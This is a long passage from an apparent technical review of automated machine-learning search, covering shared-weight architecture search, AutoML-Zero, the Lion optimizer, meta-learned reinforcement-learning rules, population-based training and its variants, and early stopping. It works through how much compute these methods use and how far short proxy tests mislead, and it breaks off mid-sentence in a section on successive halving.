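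Li and Talwalkar estimate that evaluating a CIFAR-10 design takes four GPU-hours with full training, 19 minutes with early stopping and 0.8 minutes with shared weights. At these rates, one GPU could evaluate 6, about 75 or 1,800 designs a day, respectively.

Sharing weights can also allow more serial rounds of search. In the method of Bender and colleagues, the first quarter of the run only trains the shared weights. Each later step picks a design, scores it on one batch of validation images, adjusts the probability of picking similar designs, and then trains the shared weights on a batch of training images. Each of these steps provides a round of feedback, so a single run contains far more than 44 rounds. Population-based training adds rounds in a similar way, but it trains a separate network for each candidate.

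The random search with shared weights did not use this extra depth. It trained the weights on random designs, then scored thousands more in one round. DARTS, which learns throughout the run, beat it by only 0.07 points. Most of the compute savings on CIFAR-10 therefore seem to come from using less compute per test rather than from running more rounds.

Quick scores can be misleading. When Li and Talwalkar trained four DARTS designs from scratch, the best after 100 passes through the data was the worst after 600. Scores from shared weights are noisier still, because some parts of the large network get less training than others. In the largest space that Bender and colleagues searched, each layer has 252 possible configurations. If each had its own weights and the search picked them evenly, each would receive only 1/252 of the training. The researchers therefore let configurations share most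 of their weights, and often switched on all the options at once early in the run so that none would be undertrained. In the middle-sized of their three spaces, this early training accounted for nearly half of the total gain in quality.

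## AutoML-Zero and Lion: programs that can be tested quickly

After evolving image networks, researchers at Google turned to learning algorithms that they could test on much smaller problems. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues evolved complete algorithms from empty programs, using tests that can take less than a millisecond. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues evolved a rule for updating a network's weights, using tests of about 20 minutes. Such short tests allow far more rounds of selection than the 40 or so in the image-network search, but the winning program may suit only the small problems it was tested on.

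### A learning algorithm in three functions

A candidate in AutoML-Zero is a program made of three functions that share a small memory for numbers, vectors and matrices. Setup runs once and can fill the memory with starting values. Predict reads one example and writes a prediction. Learn then receives the correct answer and can change the memory, for instance by adjusting weights. A test runs Predict and Learn in turn on each training example, then runs Predict alone on new examples and measures the accuracy.

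The functions are built from a set of 65 operations, such as addition, sine and matrix multiplication. Real and colleagues chose only operations that students typically learn by high school, and left out derivatives. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, therefore had to evolve from simpler steps.

The search chooses parents and removes the oldest programs as the image-network search did, but it picks each parent from a sample of 10 instead of 25. A change can insert or delete an instruction, alter one argument, or replace a whole function with random instructions.

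In each task, the program must tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. A random matrix first compresses every image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256, which makes the test faster. In the main experiments, a program's score is its median accuracy over one to ten such tasks.

Those experiments used 10,000 processes, each on one CPU core, for five days. In 13 of 20 experiments, the resulting algorithm beat a hand-designed two-layer neural network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. Real and colleagues then tuned the best algorithm's constants for full-size images. It reached 84.1 percent accuracy, compared with 82.2 percent for the two-layer network and 77.7 percent for logistic regression, a simple linear method. It also beat both on three other image collections.

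The winning program contained several techniques that human designers also use. It added noise to its inputs, scaled each gradient to a standard length, and made predictions with the sum of its weights over all of training. Removing this last feature lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, more than removing any other.

### How deep one core can search

Each core tests 2,000 to 10,000 candidates a second, or 0.9 to 4.3 billion over five days, while one GPU in the image-network search tested about 44 in a week. A parent in a population of 100 is on average about 50 tests old when it reproduces, so a line of descent can span 17 to 86 million generations in those five days.

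The rate overstates the number of full tests because it counts duplicates, which need only a lookup, and candidates that the search abandons early. Without those two shortcuts, a core would complete 100 to 500 full tests a second.

Some experiments also used longer tests. In one set of simplified runs, a process took about 12 hours to carry out 100 billion training steps, or 2.3 million a second. At that speed, a test with ten tasks of 80,000 steps each takes about a third of a second. A core could complete about 1.2 million such tests in five days, enough for roughly 25,000 generations, so serial depth does not limit the search even with these longer tests.

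### Duplicates, hurdles and migration

Many mutations have no effect, for instance when a new instruction writes to memory that the program never reads. To avoid testing the same algorithm again, the search trains each new program for ten steps, runs it on ten validation examples, and turns the 20 rounded predictions into a fingerprint. If the fingerprint matches one of the 100,000 in a cache, the search reuses the old score. This raises throughput about fourfold. The duplicate stays in the population because its idle instructions may become useful after a later mutation.

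Hurdles raise throughput by a further factor of five by stopping unpromising tests early. The search abandons any candidate whose accuracy falls below the 75th percentile of the distinct accuracies in the current population, so the threshold rises as the population improves.

Each core evolves its own population, because 10,000 cores working on a single population would have to report 20 to 100 million results to it every second. After every 100 to 10,000 tests, a core sends 50 programs to a central server, which returns 50 drawn at random from all the cores. Through this migration, a good program can spread without any core having to wait for another.

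Real and colleagues also used a different task, distinguishing handwritten digits, on half of the cores to keep the populations diverse. Searching on digits alone gave worse results on the image tasks than searching on both.

### Ten, a hundred and a thousand processes

Real and colleagues measured the effect of these devices at different scales by running a simplified search with 10, 100 and 1,000 processes. They compressed each image to 16 numbers and allowed only the operations that a small neural network needs. The table shows the average accuracy on unseen tasks of the best program from each run. Each row adds one device to those above it.

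| Method | 10 processes | 100 processes | 1,000 processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate populations | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.703 |
| + migration | 0.701 | 0.704 | 0.707 |
| + duplicate detection | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.724 |
| + handwritten digits | 0.704 | 0.710 | 0.729 |
| + hurdles (full method) | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.738 |
| Runs of the full method that beat a neural network | 0% | 10% | 53% |

The neural network in the last row scored 0.750. Runs with 1,000 processes lasted five days. Real and colleagues describe the smaller experiments as the same apart from the number of processes, which implies that those also lasted five days, although they do not say so directly.

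Using a hundred times as many processes gained almost nothing with separate populations but 0.033 with the full method. Migration alone added only 0.004 at the largest scale, which is within the margin of error. Faster tests also made up for a shortage of cores. A hundred processes with the full method scored 0.714, compared with 0.707 for 1,000 processes with migration alone, although the shortcuts gave them only about twice the total throughput. Some of that advantage came from the handwritten digits, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of speed.

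In the full method, the jump from 100 to 1,000 processes looks like the effect of having ten times as many tries. If one run with 100 processes succeeds 10 percent of the time, at least one of ten independent runs succeeds with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

The observed 53 percent has a margin of 18 points either way, so it is consistent with this figure. The accuracies of the 100-process runs have a standard deviation of about 0.015. If they were normally distributed, the best of ten would average about 0.737, almost exactly what a single run with 1,000 processes achieved. Linking the ten groups through migration therefore gave no visible benefit over running them separately and keeping the best program.

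In a second set of experiments, each run lasted about 12 hours and adding processes helped less. The full method beat logistic regression in 3 percent of runs with one process, 23 percent with ten and 59 percent with 100. Ten independent runs of ten processes each would include at least one success 93 percent of the time. That figure overstates the advantage of separate runs, because it assumes that someone could always tell which of them had succeeded. Migration may also have lowered the success rate by spreading one mediocre line of programs to every population.

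In the same short runs, the full method reached an accuracy of 0.693 with ten processes, slightly above the 0.691 that 100 processes reached without the shortcuts and the digits. Neither set of experiments varied the length of the run, so they do not show whether running ten times longer would have helped more than using ten times as many cores.

### Evolution against random search

Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Real and colleagues measured how rare by generating random programs for simple tasks. For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, only about one program in ten million did better than a hand-designed reference, even after they had fixed the program length and removed unnecessary operations.

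Evolution found acceptable programs five times as often as random search for the same number of tests. Each evolutionary run tested only 10,000 programs. A random search of that size succeeds about 0.1 percent of the time, so the evolutionary runs succeeded about 0.5 percent of the time. Real and colleagues counted at most one success per run, which understates evolution's advantage.

Improvements are rare here, so the chance of finding one grows almost in proportion to the number of trials. One core can try ten million programs in 17 to 83 minutes, so even random search can solve linear regression. Other simple tasks are much harder, with acceptable programs as rare as one in 10¹². One core would need 3 to 16 years to try that many programs, while 10,000 cores would need 3 to 14 hours.

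Evolution's advantage over random search grew as acceptable programs became rarer. On data generated by a small neural network, random search found no solution, while evolution rediscovered the network and a way to train it.

Selection helps because it can build a program in stages. Suppose a program needs four changes, each of which has a one-in-1,000 chance per test and raises the score. Selection finds them one after another in about 4,000 tests, whereas random search needs about 10¹² tests to find all four at once. On linear regression, selection was only five times as efficient as random search, which suggests that few unfinished programs there score better than useless ones. Longer searches can also use neutral changes, which explains why keeping duplicates helps. Crossover did not help in preliminary experiments or in the earlier search for image networks.

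### Programs that fit the test too closely

A program can score well on a small test without learning anything it could use on another task. When Real and colleagues scored programs on a single regression task, the search produced one with the correct prediction formula and the task's weights written directly into the code. Scoring on 100 tasks, each needing different weights, took longer, but the search then had to produce a program that could learn the weights, and it found gradient descent.

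The length of training and the amount of data also shaped the programs. When each candidate trained on 800 examples for ten passes, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks over time, a well-known way to finish training quickly. With 100 passes, only three of 30 did. With 80 examples, eight of 30 runs evolved a program that adds noise during training, which helps prevent a network from memorizing its data. None of the 30 control runs with 800 examples did so.

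Other winning programs relied on coincidences that failed on larger problems. One program used the length of a vector as its learning rate, because that length happened to be about right for the small images. With larger images, the length changed and accuracy could drop sharply. Real and colleagues had to find such links by reading the code and replace them by hand with tunable constants. Adapting the winner to the real task in this way offset part of the work that the fast tests had saved.

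### Lion: twenty-minute tests

Chen and colleagues searched only for an optimizer, the rule that uses the gradient to update the weights. The gradient shows how each weight affects the error. The usual optimizer for large networks is AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square.

The search used a warm start, with an initial population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. Good programs would have been hard to find otherwise, since the best of more than two million random programs was still much worse than AdamW.

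Each test trained a tiny network, either on a tenth of ImageNet or on short pieces of text, and took up to 20 minutes on one TPU V2, a Google AI chip. Each search ran on 100 of these chips for about 72 hours. One chip could therefore complete about 216 tests in a row, and the whole search about 21,600, which is consistent with the 20,000 to 30,000 evaluations that Chen and colleagues report. The search could go about five times as deep as the image-network search in less than half the time.

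The search generated ten times as many programs as it tested. Before running a program, it traced how the outputs depended on the inputs, which took almost no time. The tracing caught errors and showed whether an earlier program had done the same calculation. By the end of a search, about 89 percent of new programs were duplicates. The tracing also removed instructions that had no effect, which made the programs about a third as long.

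Chen and colleagues used additional machines to repeat the search independently, because results varied widely from one search to the next. They ran five searches from AdamW, then another round from the best program so far. The restart helped after the original search had levelled off. The searches used about 3,000 chip-days in total. At 300 chip-days each, that is ten searches, which suggests that the second round also had five. Two rounds take about six days, long enough for about 430 successive tests along one line of descent.

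Evolution clearly beat random search and a search that could only tune AdamW's constants, even though both had four times as much compute. With fewer rounds, evolution mostly produced simple variants of AdamW, so the additional rounds helped it move away from its starting point.

### The funnel

Chen and colleagues wanted an optimizer that would work on training runs more than 10,000 times as large as the test. The test took 20 minutes on a single TPU V2, so a run 10,000 times as large would take about 139 days on the same chip. To see whether progress on the small test carried over, they checked programs on a task about 500 times as large. In every search, the score on the larger task eventually began to fall while the score on the small test kept rising, which they call meta-overfitting.

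Overfitting began about 15 percent of the way through one search and about 90 percent of the way through another. Half of the 50 searches overfitted early, and those that overfitted later tended to find better programs. If a search starts to overfit at 15 percent, most of its 72 hours only improve the fit to the small test, so the quality of that test, rather than the time available, limits the search's useful depth.

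Chen and colleagues therefore kept the long tests out of the search itself and ran them only on the most promising programs. A program had to beat the baseline on a task ten times as large before they tried it on one 100 times as large.

The winner of this process still contained unnecessary steps, such as an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine. Chen and colleagues removed these by hand and obtained Lion, which works in three steps:

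1. Combine the current gradient with a running average of past gradients, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Keep only the sign of each number in the result, and move every weight by the same amount in the direction that reduces the error. A separate term also shrinks all the weights slightly.
3. Update the running average with the new gradient, at a weight of 0.01.

Lion stores one running average instead of AdamW's two, so it needs less memory.

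### Where Lion helped

The gains carried over to many larger image models. A vision transformer, an image network based on the design behind most language models, reached 77.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet with Lion and 75.5 percent with AdamW. On a larger collection of images, Lion cut training compute by up to a factor of five. An image generator trained with Lion matched AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps. Google also uses Lion in its system for predicting clicks on search ads.

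In other cases Lion made little difference. The gap was small on ResNets, an older type of image network, and shrank when the researchers heavily distorted the training images to prevent memorization. Lion did not improve text prediction in language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters. The models trained with Lion scored slightly better on a set of language tasks, but Chen and colleagues consider text prediction the more reliable measure. On smaller language models, Lion sped up training by 1.5 to 2 times.

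Batch size, the number of examples in each training step, also mattered. Lion worked best with batches of 4,096 images, while AdamW did best with 256. The tests during the search used batches of 64, and Chen and colleagues expect Lion to have little or no advantage with batches smaller than that. The search could not have selected for Lion's benefit from large batches, so that benefit was a fortunate side effect.

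*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* reported better results for Lion on language tasks, but according to *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025), Liu and colleagues (2024) did not confirm this on a model with 355 million parameters. In their tests, AdamW did slightly better than Lion, and their own optimizer, Sophia, did best. The 2025 paper points out that researchers know how to tune their own optimizer better than its rivals, which may explain such results. The same caveat applies to Lion's original evaluation and to Sophia's.

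*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) shows why short tests are especially risky for optimizers. In training runs on one or two billion tokens (pieces of text), many newer optimizers beat AdamW on a model with 124 million parameters. With longer training, AdamW narrowed the gap with two of the strongest, SOAP and D-Muon. Lion benefited from larger batches, as Chen and colleagues also found.

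A more recent search, *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), scored candidates after only 500 training steps, compared with 20,000 to 30,000 for Lion. Like Lion, the winner used signs, which its designers regard as independent evidence for the idea, but it kept parts of AdamW. Its running averages discount old gradients faster than Adam's, which may simply suit a 500-step run. The designers recommend checking this on longer runs.

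### Learning rules for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, for example by playing a video game. Testing a learning rule then means simulating the game as well as training the agent. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) leaves the evolution of symbolic programs out of its experiments for this reason, noting that a single Lion search needed 30,000 evaluations.

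It also describes an obstacle to parallel testing. A GPU can test many candidates at once if they all perform the same operations with different numbers. Programs with different instructions are much harder to run side by side, so a search over programs can test fewer candidates at once on each chip.

A search can avoid both problems by writing the learning rule as a neural network. All candidates then have the same structure, and the search only adjusts the network's parameters. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) trained such a rule entirely on toy environments. The rule also worked on Atari games, although it was not yet state of the art.

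Five years later, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presented a much stronger rule. One version, Disco57, came from training on 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, from a broader set of environments. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes Disco103 as matching or surpassing human-designed rules on the Atari, Procgen and Crafter benchmarks.

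The method uses meta-gradients instead of selection. Many agents learn in parallel with the current rule. The system then works backwards through their learning updates to calculate how a small change to each parameter of the rule would have affected their rewards, and adjusts all the parameters accordingly. A gradient gives a direction for every parameter, whereas selection only shows which candidates did best. However, the rule's effects must change smoothly with its parameters, so the method cannot insert or delete instructions as AutoML-Zero does.

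This also removes the need to wait for a complete test, because meta-gradients can improve the rule many times within a single agent lifetime. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller search that follows the same procedure, the original search trained each agent for 20 to 200 million steps before replacing it. The best version of Disco57 took about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in total. That is enough for 3 to 30 complete agent lifetimes in a row on each game, or fewer if several agents shared the steps. A search that scored rules only after full training would therefore have had at most 30 rounds of selection.

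*GREMLIN* used 32 parallel agents and about 150 times fewer steps. Its agents trained for 100,000 to one million steps, averaging about 250,000, so each of the 32 slots could run roughly 22 lifetimes in a row. *GREMLIN* kept lifetimes short mainly to save compute and did not check whether the agents had finished learning. It then evaluated the resulting rules on new agents that trained for four million steps, four times the longest lifetime in the search.

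## Population-based training: many rounds of selection inside one training run

Meta-gradients can improve a learning rule many times while an agent is still training, and population-based training gets a similar effect from selection. It trains a group of networks in parallel with different hyperparameters, and periodically replaces the weights and hyperparameters of the weakest networks with those of stronger ones. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) presented it as a way to tune hyperparameters within the time of a single training run.

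### The algorithm

The two usual ways of tuning are sequential tuning and parallel random search. In sequential tuning, a researcher or a program uses the results of each run to choose the settings for the next. This generally finds the best settings but takes as long as all the runs together. Parallel random search starts many runs at once with random settings and keeps the best. It takes only as long as one run, but no run uses results from the others.

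Population-based training starts like random search and then lets the runs exchange results:

1. Start a population of networks, each on its own worker, with random weights and randomly drawn hyperparameters.
2. Train each network for a set number of steps.
3. Score it, and write the score, weights and settings to shared storage.
4. Exploit: if the score is in the bottom fifth of the population, discard the network and copy the weights and settings of a random member of the top fifth.
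5. Explore: multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random.
6. Continue training from the copied weights and return to step 2. At the end, keep the best network.

Some of the experiments used other rules for step 4. In one, a worker picks a single random rival and copies it only if a statistical test indicates that the rival is better. Each worker goes through the steps at its own pace, so no worker has to wait for a slow run. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes the process mathematically as continuous training interrupted by occasional jumps, in which a fitter network's weights and settings replace those of another network.

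The score used for selection can differ from the quantity that training optimizes. In the translation experiments, gradient descent minimized an ordinary training error, while selection used BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. Gradient descent usually cannot optimize BLEU directly.

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two workers that each adjust two numbers, a and b, to maximize 1.2 − (a² + b²), which peaks at 1.2 when both are zero. Both workers start at a = b = 0.9, but one worker's gradient shrinks only a and the other's shrinks only b. Trained separately, each gets stuck near 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. When the weaker worker copies the stronger one every four steps and slightly changes its own direction, the pair reaches the optimum. Most of the gain comes from copying, which lets progress on one number become the starting point for progress on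 the other.

### The amortization calculation

Suppose a full training run takes 100 hours, and 40 workers each train one network and compare scores every two hours. The population then goes through 50 rounds of selection in a single run. The table compares this with other ways of using workers and time.

| Method | Rounds of selection | Wall-clock hours | Worker-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, 40 workers | 1 | 100 | 4,000 |
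| Population-based training, 40 workers | 50 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Sequential tuning, one worker | 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Generations of 40 full runs | 50 | 5,000 | 200,000 |

The bound on serial depth, T/τ, still holds for population-based training, but the evaluation time τ is now two hours instead of 100. Each round continues the training of the round before, so 50 rounds take no longer than one full run, while 50 full runs in a row would take about seven months. If the bottom fifth of the population gets new settings in every round, the search tries about 390 settings in addition to the 40 it started with.

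The extra depth matters because each exploration step is small. Raising a learning rate tenfold takes 13 successive increases of 20 percent. Fifty rounds leave room for several such sequences, while random search cannot make successive changes. The populations in the translation and image-generation experiments had 200 rounds. On Atari games, the agents trained for 250 million steps and became eligible for selection every one to ten million steps, which gives 25 to 250 rounds.

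A second benefit is that the settings can change during training. Sequential tuning and random search normally look for one fixed setting or a simple schedule chosen in advance. In population-based training, a line of descent uses one setting early in the run and another later, so the winning model comes with a schedule that nobody designed. For translation, the learning rate jumped by three orders of magnitude near the start and then decayed, much like the schedule that experts had tuned by hand. The rate of one type of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, rose almost tenfold, fell back and then slowly climbed again, a pattern few people would have thought to try.

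### The original results

The reinforcement-learning experiments compared population-based training with random search on the same number of workers. The translation baseline used settings found through extensive hand tuning and automated search, and the image-generation baseline used the best of several hand-designed learning-rate schedules.

| Task | Workers | Measure | Baseline | Population-based training |
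|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 DeepMind Lab levels (3D navigation and memory) | 40 | percent of human score | 93 | 106 |
| Four Atari games | 80 | percent of human score | 147 | 181 |
| Six StarCraft II mini-games | 30 | percent of human score | 36 | 39 |
| English-to-German translation | 32 | BLEU, test set | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Generating small images | 45 | Inception score | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The gains are largest in reinforcement learning on DeepMind Lab and Atari, where the data an agent sees depend on what it has already learned, so the best settings shift during training. Luck also matters more there. When an agent happens to discover a useful behaviour early, others acquire it by copying its weights. The translation gain is small, but the baseline was hard to beat, and the model was a reduced version of the best systems of the time.

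Jaderberg and colleagues varied the population size on the Atari games, with three runs for each condition. Averaged over the four games, population-based training with ten workers scored 1 percent below random search with ten. With 20, 40 and 80 workers, it scored 21, 23 and 29 percent above random search of the same size. Both methods had the same amount of time, so the experiment isolates the effect of extra workers. Going from 20 to 80 workers raised the score of population-based training by about 28 percent and that of random search by about 18 percent. Jaderberg and colleagues recommend 20 to 40 workers, because larger populations still improve results but with diminishing returns.

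They also tested whether a worker should copy only the settings, only the weights, or both, using 20 workers on four DeepMind Lab levels. The table shows the scores.

| Level | Random search | Settings only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Memory: water maze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe with colours | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
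| Maze with a random goal | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Copying both weights and settings beat random search on all four levels. Copying weights alone beat it on two and lost on two, and copying settings alone beat it on only one. A setting that works for a strong network may not work for the weaker one that receives it. Copying weights alone spreads one agent's lucky gains but leaves the schedule of settings unchanged.

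In the Atari and image-generation experiments, all the final agents in each population descended from a single initial network, although several other lines had survived for a long time. With only one line left, a population can no longer recover an approach that selection eliminated early.

### Settings that pay off too soon

The setting that scores best after two hours of training can differ from the one that is best over 100 hours. The learning rate is the clearest example. A network trained with a high rate scores somewhat poorly, but its weights move around a lot and keep reaching better regions. Lowering the rate lets the weights settle, and accuracy jumps at once. Selection favours networks that have made this jump, so the population ends up with a low rate long before the search for better regions is over.

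Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured the damage on ImageNet. They used populations of 50 standard networks (ResNet-50) and selected every 2,400 steps, or about every two passes through the training images. The usual hand-tuned schedule keeps the learning rate high until the 30th pass. By then the population has been through about 15 rounds of selection, and in any of them a network that cuts its learning rate gains an immediate advantage.

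Each method's best schedule was replayed from scratch on the full training set. The schedule from population-based training reached 71.7 percent accuracy, compared with 76.6 percent for the hand-tuned schedule. All 50 workers had tested settings against the same misleading score, so adding more workers would hardly have helped.

Their remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. The first group selects on current accuracy, as usual. In every other group, a network scores well if it improves quickly when trained with the settings of the next, greedier group. Separate workers, called evaluators, measure this by copying a network from the less greedy group, training the copy with the best settings of the greedier group and recording its progress. To compare two such records, the method finds the stretch where both networks have about the same accuracy and checks which improves faster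 from there. If an evaluator's network overtakes its counterpart in the greedier group, the counterpart adopts the evaluator's weights. The final network has therefore trained with the settings of each group in turn, usually with high learning rates first.

FIRE PBT reached 76.5 percent with 50 workers, 18 of them evaluators, matching the hand-tuned schedule. With only 22 workers it reached 76.0 percent, well above ordinary population-based training with 50. Matching the hand-tuned schedule is a good result for an automatic method, but it did not improve on what experts already knew. The method also assumes that, of two networks with similar accuracy and settings, the one that improves faster will end up better.

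### More rounds, worse results

In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) found that the interval between selections matters as much as the number of rounds. They trained 32 agents to control simulated bodies, with selection every million steps, and compared the results after 50 million steps (50 rounds of selection) and a billion steps (1,000 rounds). Each result is an average over the middle half of seven runs.

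| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | Population-based training, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | Population-based training, 1 billion | Multiple frequencies, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
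| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

Early on, population-based training roughly matched or beat random search on four of the five tasks, but by the end it trailed on four of the five. On Walker2D, the last 950 rounds of selection added only 48 points, while random search more than doubled its score.

Doulazmi and colleagues describe two ways a population can get stuck. In hyperparameter collapse, the learning rate falls too early and keeps falling, as it did on ImageNet. In diversity collapse, repeated copying fills the population with near-identical networks. To separate the two, they fixed all the hyperparameters and let the agents copy only weights. Population-based training could still fall behind independent runs, so copying alone can do harm. Hyperparameter collapse also hurt performance on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, where copying weights with fixed hyperparameters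 did better than also tuning them.

Selecting less often helped, and most of the versions that selected every 10, 25 or 50 million steps beat random search. The best interval was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah. Over a billion steps, those intervals would give 20 and 40 rounds instead of 1,000. The interval between selections acts as a proxy task, because shortening it allows more rounds but worsens the score, as a smaller network or a shorter test does.

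Their own method runs four groups of eight agents, each with a different interval, from one million to 50 million steps. An agent in a fast group that falls behind a slow group copies weights and settings from it, since the fast group has probably been too greedy. An agent in a slow group that falls behind a fast one copies only the weights, so that a learning rate that dropped too early does not spread. This method had the highest score on all five tasks at both points. On Humanoid and Walker2D, it beat random search by about a third after a billion steps.

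### Populations of four

A large population can change its hyperparameters at random because a few of the changes will turn out well. *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL* (Parker-Holder, Desai and colleagues, 2021) used populations of only four agents. Each run had about 50 chances to choose new values, which is too few to search several hyperparameters at once by random steps.

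PB2, the bandit method they built on, fits a statistical model to every result so far and predicts how much the score will rise over the next interval under each setting. It then picks a setting with a large predicted gain or high uncertainty. The model gives more weight to recent results because the best settings change during training. PB2 also treats settings that other agents are currently testing as partly explored, so that agents don't repeat each other's tests.

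PB2 still chose randomly among non-numerical options, such as the type of distortion to apply to training images. Parker-Holder and colleagues extended the method to handle these. They compared average scores on seven Procgen games, which continually generate new levels, using a scale that set PB2 at 100. Ordinary population-based training averaged 86 and the best extension 112, though results varied widely between runs. Enlarging the population from 4 agents to 12 raised the best extension's score in the game BigFish from 10.6 to 16.

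PB2 chooses settings more carefully, but it is still greedy. It adds up the gains from all the intervals and treats each gain as a function of only the current settings and the stage of training. This ignores how a setting can limit later gains, as an early cut in the learning rate does. In tests by Doulazmi and colleagues, PB2 matched or beat ordinary population-based training in most environments but consistently fell behind random search in the long run. Those tests used 32 agents, more than PB2 needs. Parker-Holder and colleagues, who developed PB2, suggest that random exploration may be preferable when each test takes very little compute and a large cluster is available, because there are then enough trials to cover the options.

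### Language models

Population-based training has been common in reinforcement learning for games and robots but rare for language models. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied it to post-training, the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text. The models practised on puzzles, mathematics, programming and office-style tasks, and earned a reward when an automatic check accepted the answer. Each population had eight learners with four graphics processors each and trained for 66 hours, or 90 hours on one benchmark. Xu and colleagues compared the populations with eight independent runs that used the same resources.

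Training language models required several changes to the algorithm. Some settings make a training step many times slower, so comparing the latest scores would favour learners that had used more computing time. The method therefore compares learners' scores at the same accumulated running time, which also avoids some of the evaluation-time bias seen in the image-network searches. A learner copies another's weights only if it is in the bottom quarter and far behind the best of the others. If the lag is smaller, it keeps its weights and changes its settings.

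The caution is sensible because the scores are noisy. Each score on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, came from 229 puzzles attempted twice each. If all the attempts were independent, a score near 77 percent would have a standard error of about two points.

On Enigmata, a learner received a new score about every 0.4 hours, or roughly 165 times in a run. Xu and colleagues tried starting from settings they had tuned by hand over several earlier runs, and from plausible but worse settings, such as a higher learning rate. The table gives test accuracy in percent near the end of training. "Best" means the learner that scored highest on the separate validation puzzles.

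| Method | Tuned start: average of eight | Tuned start: best | Poor start: average of eight | Poor start: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 75.4 | 78.0 | 40.9 | 45.9 |
| Copying without changing settings | 77.7 | 77.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Full method | 77.6 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 76.7 |

With well-tuned settings, the full method raised the average by about two points, but its best learner was only 0.1 points ahead of the best independent run. Someone who needs only one model would have gained almost nothing on this benchmark. Xu and colleagues report larger average gaps on the other three benchmarks.

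From the poor start, the independent runs improved at first, then lost their gains and never recovered. The population reached 76.7 percent in one run, about 1.4 points below the best result from the tuned start. Finding the tuned settings had taken several earlier runs, one after another, so population-based training replaced most of the serial work of tuning.

Copying alone recovered most of the loss, because a learner whose training collapses can continue from a copy of a healthy one. Changing the settings added another six points. In the run with the tuned start, the population's learning rate first rose and then fell. Late in training, the learners also collected more attempts per puzzle, which makes each update slower but more precise.

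### What inherited weights cannot test

A child can inherit its parent's weights only if they fit. Changing a learning rate doesn't alter a network's shape, but adding a layer does, and Dalibard and Jaderberg call including such changes an open research question. The 2017 search for image networks partly avoided the problem by keeping the weights of every layer whose shape stayed the same. Doulazmi and colleagues mention another method, BG-PBT, which trains the new network to imitate the old one. This carries over the old network's behaviour without its weights, but the imitation takes training time.

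Other changes act only at the start of training. For example, a different way of choosing the random initial weights makes no difference to a network already 20 hours into its run. With selection every two hours, only the first of the 50 rounds could detect such an improvement.

This limit matters most for new learning algorithms. A rule tried in the middle of a run has to continue training a network that other rules have trained, so its score is weak evidence of whether it could train one from random weights. Later rounds would never test whether a rule is excellent in the first hours of training. Algorithms also store different information, so a network that switches from Lion to AdamW, for example, has to build up AdamW's second running average from nothing. The programs in AutoML-Zero are even harder to mix, because each one uses the shared memory in its own way, and a child with a different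 layout could not use its parent's memory. Xu and colleagues did let their learners switch between two reinforcement-learning objectives during a run, but both objectives act on the same weights.

Even ordinary settings lose some of their value outside the run that produced them. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained new agents on DeepMind Lab with a population's final settings, the agents did worse than the population. Xu and colleagues combined a population's final settings into one configuration and trained eight new models with it from the start, which beat the original baseline but not the population. The ImageNet schedules held up better. A new network trained from scratch with the FIRE PBT schedule reached about the same accuracy, though checking this took one more full run.

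A search for learning algorithms that must work from scratch therefore takes the full evaluation time again, as does any improvement that requires retraining a frontier model from the beginning.

### Stopping weak runs early

Asynchronous successive halving (ASHA) also saves time by judging partly trained networks, but it starts every candidate from scratch. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018) introduced it for searches with many workers, and Li and Talwalkar's early-stopping search over image networks used the same principle.

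Successive halving gives every candidate a short test, keeps the best fraction, trains those for longer, and repeats. The checkpoints are called rungs. Syne Tune's *Asynchronous Successive Halving and Hyperband*, a tutorial for a tuning library, uses rungs at 1, 3, 9 and 27 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data, and a full run lasts 81. Suppose that 81 workers each start one random setting. After one epoch, the best 27 continue to three epochs, the best nine of those to nine epochs, the best three to 27, and the last one to 81. If each network resumes from where it stopped, the winner finishes after

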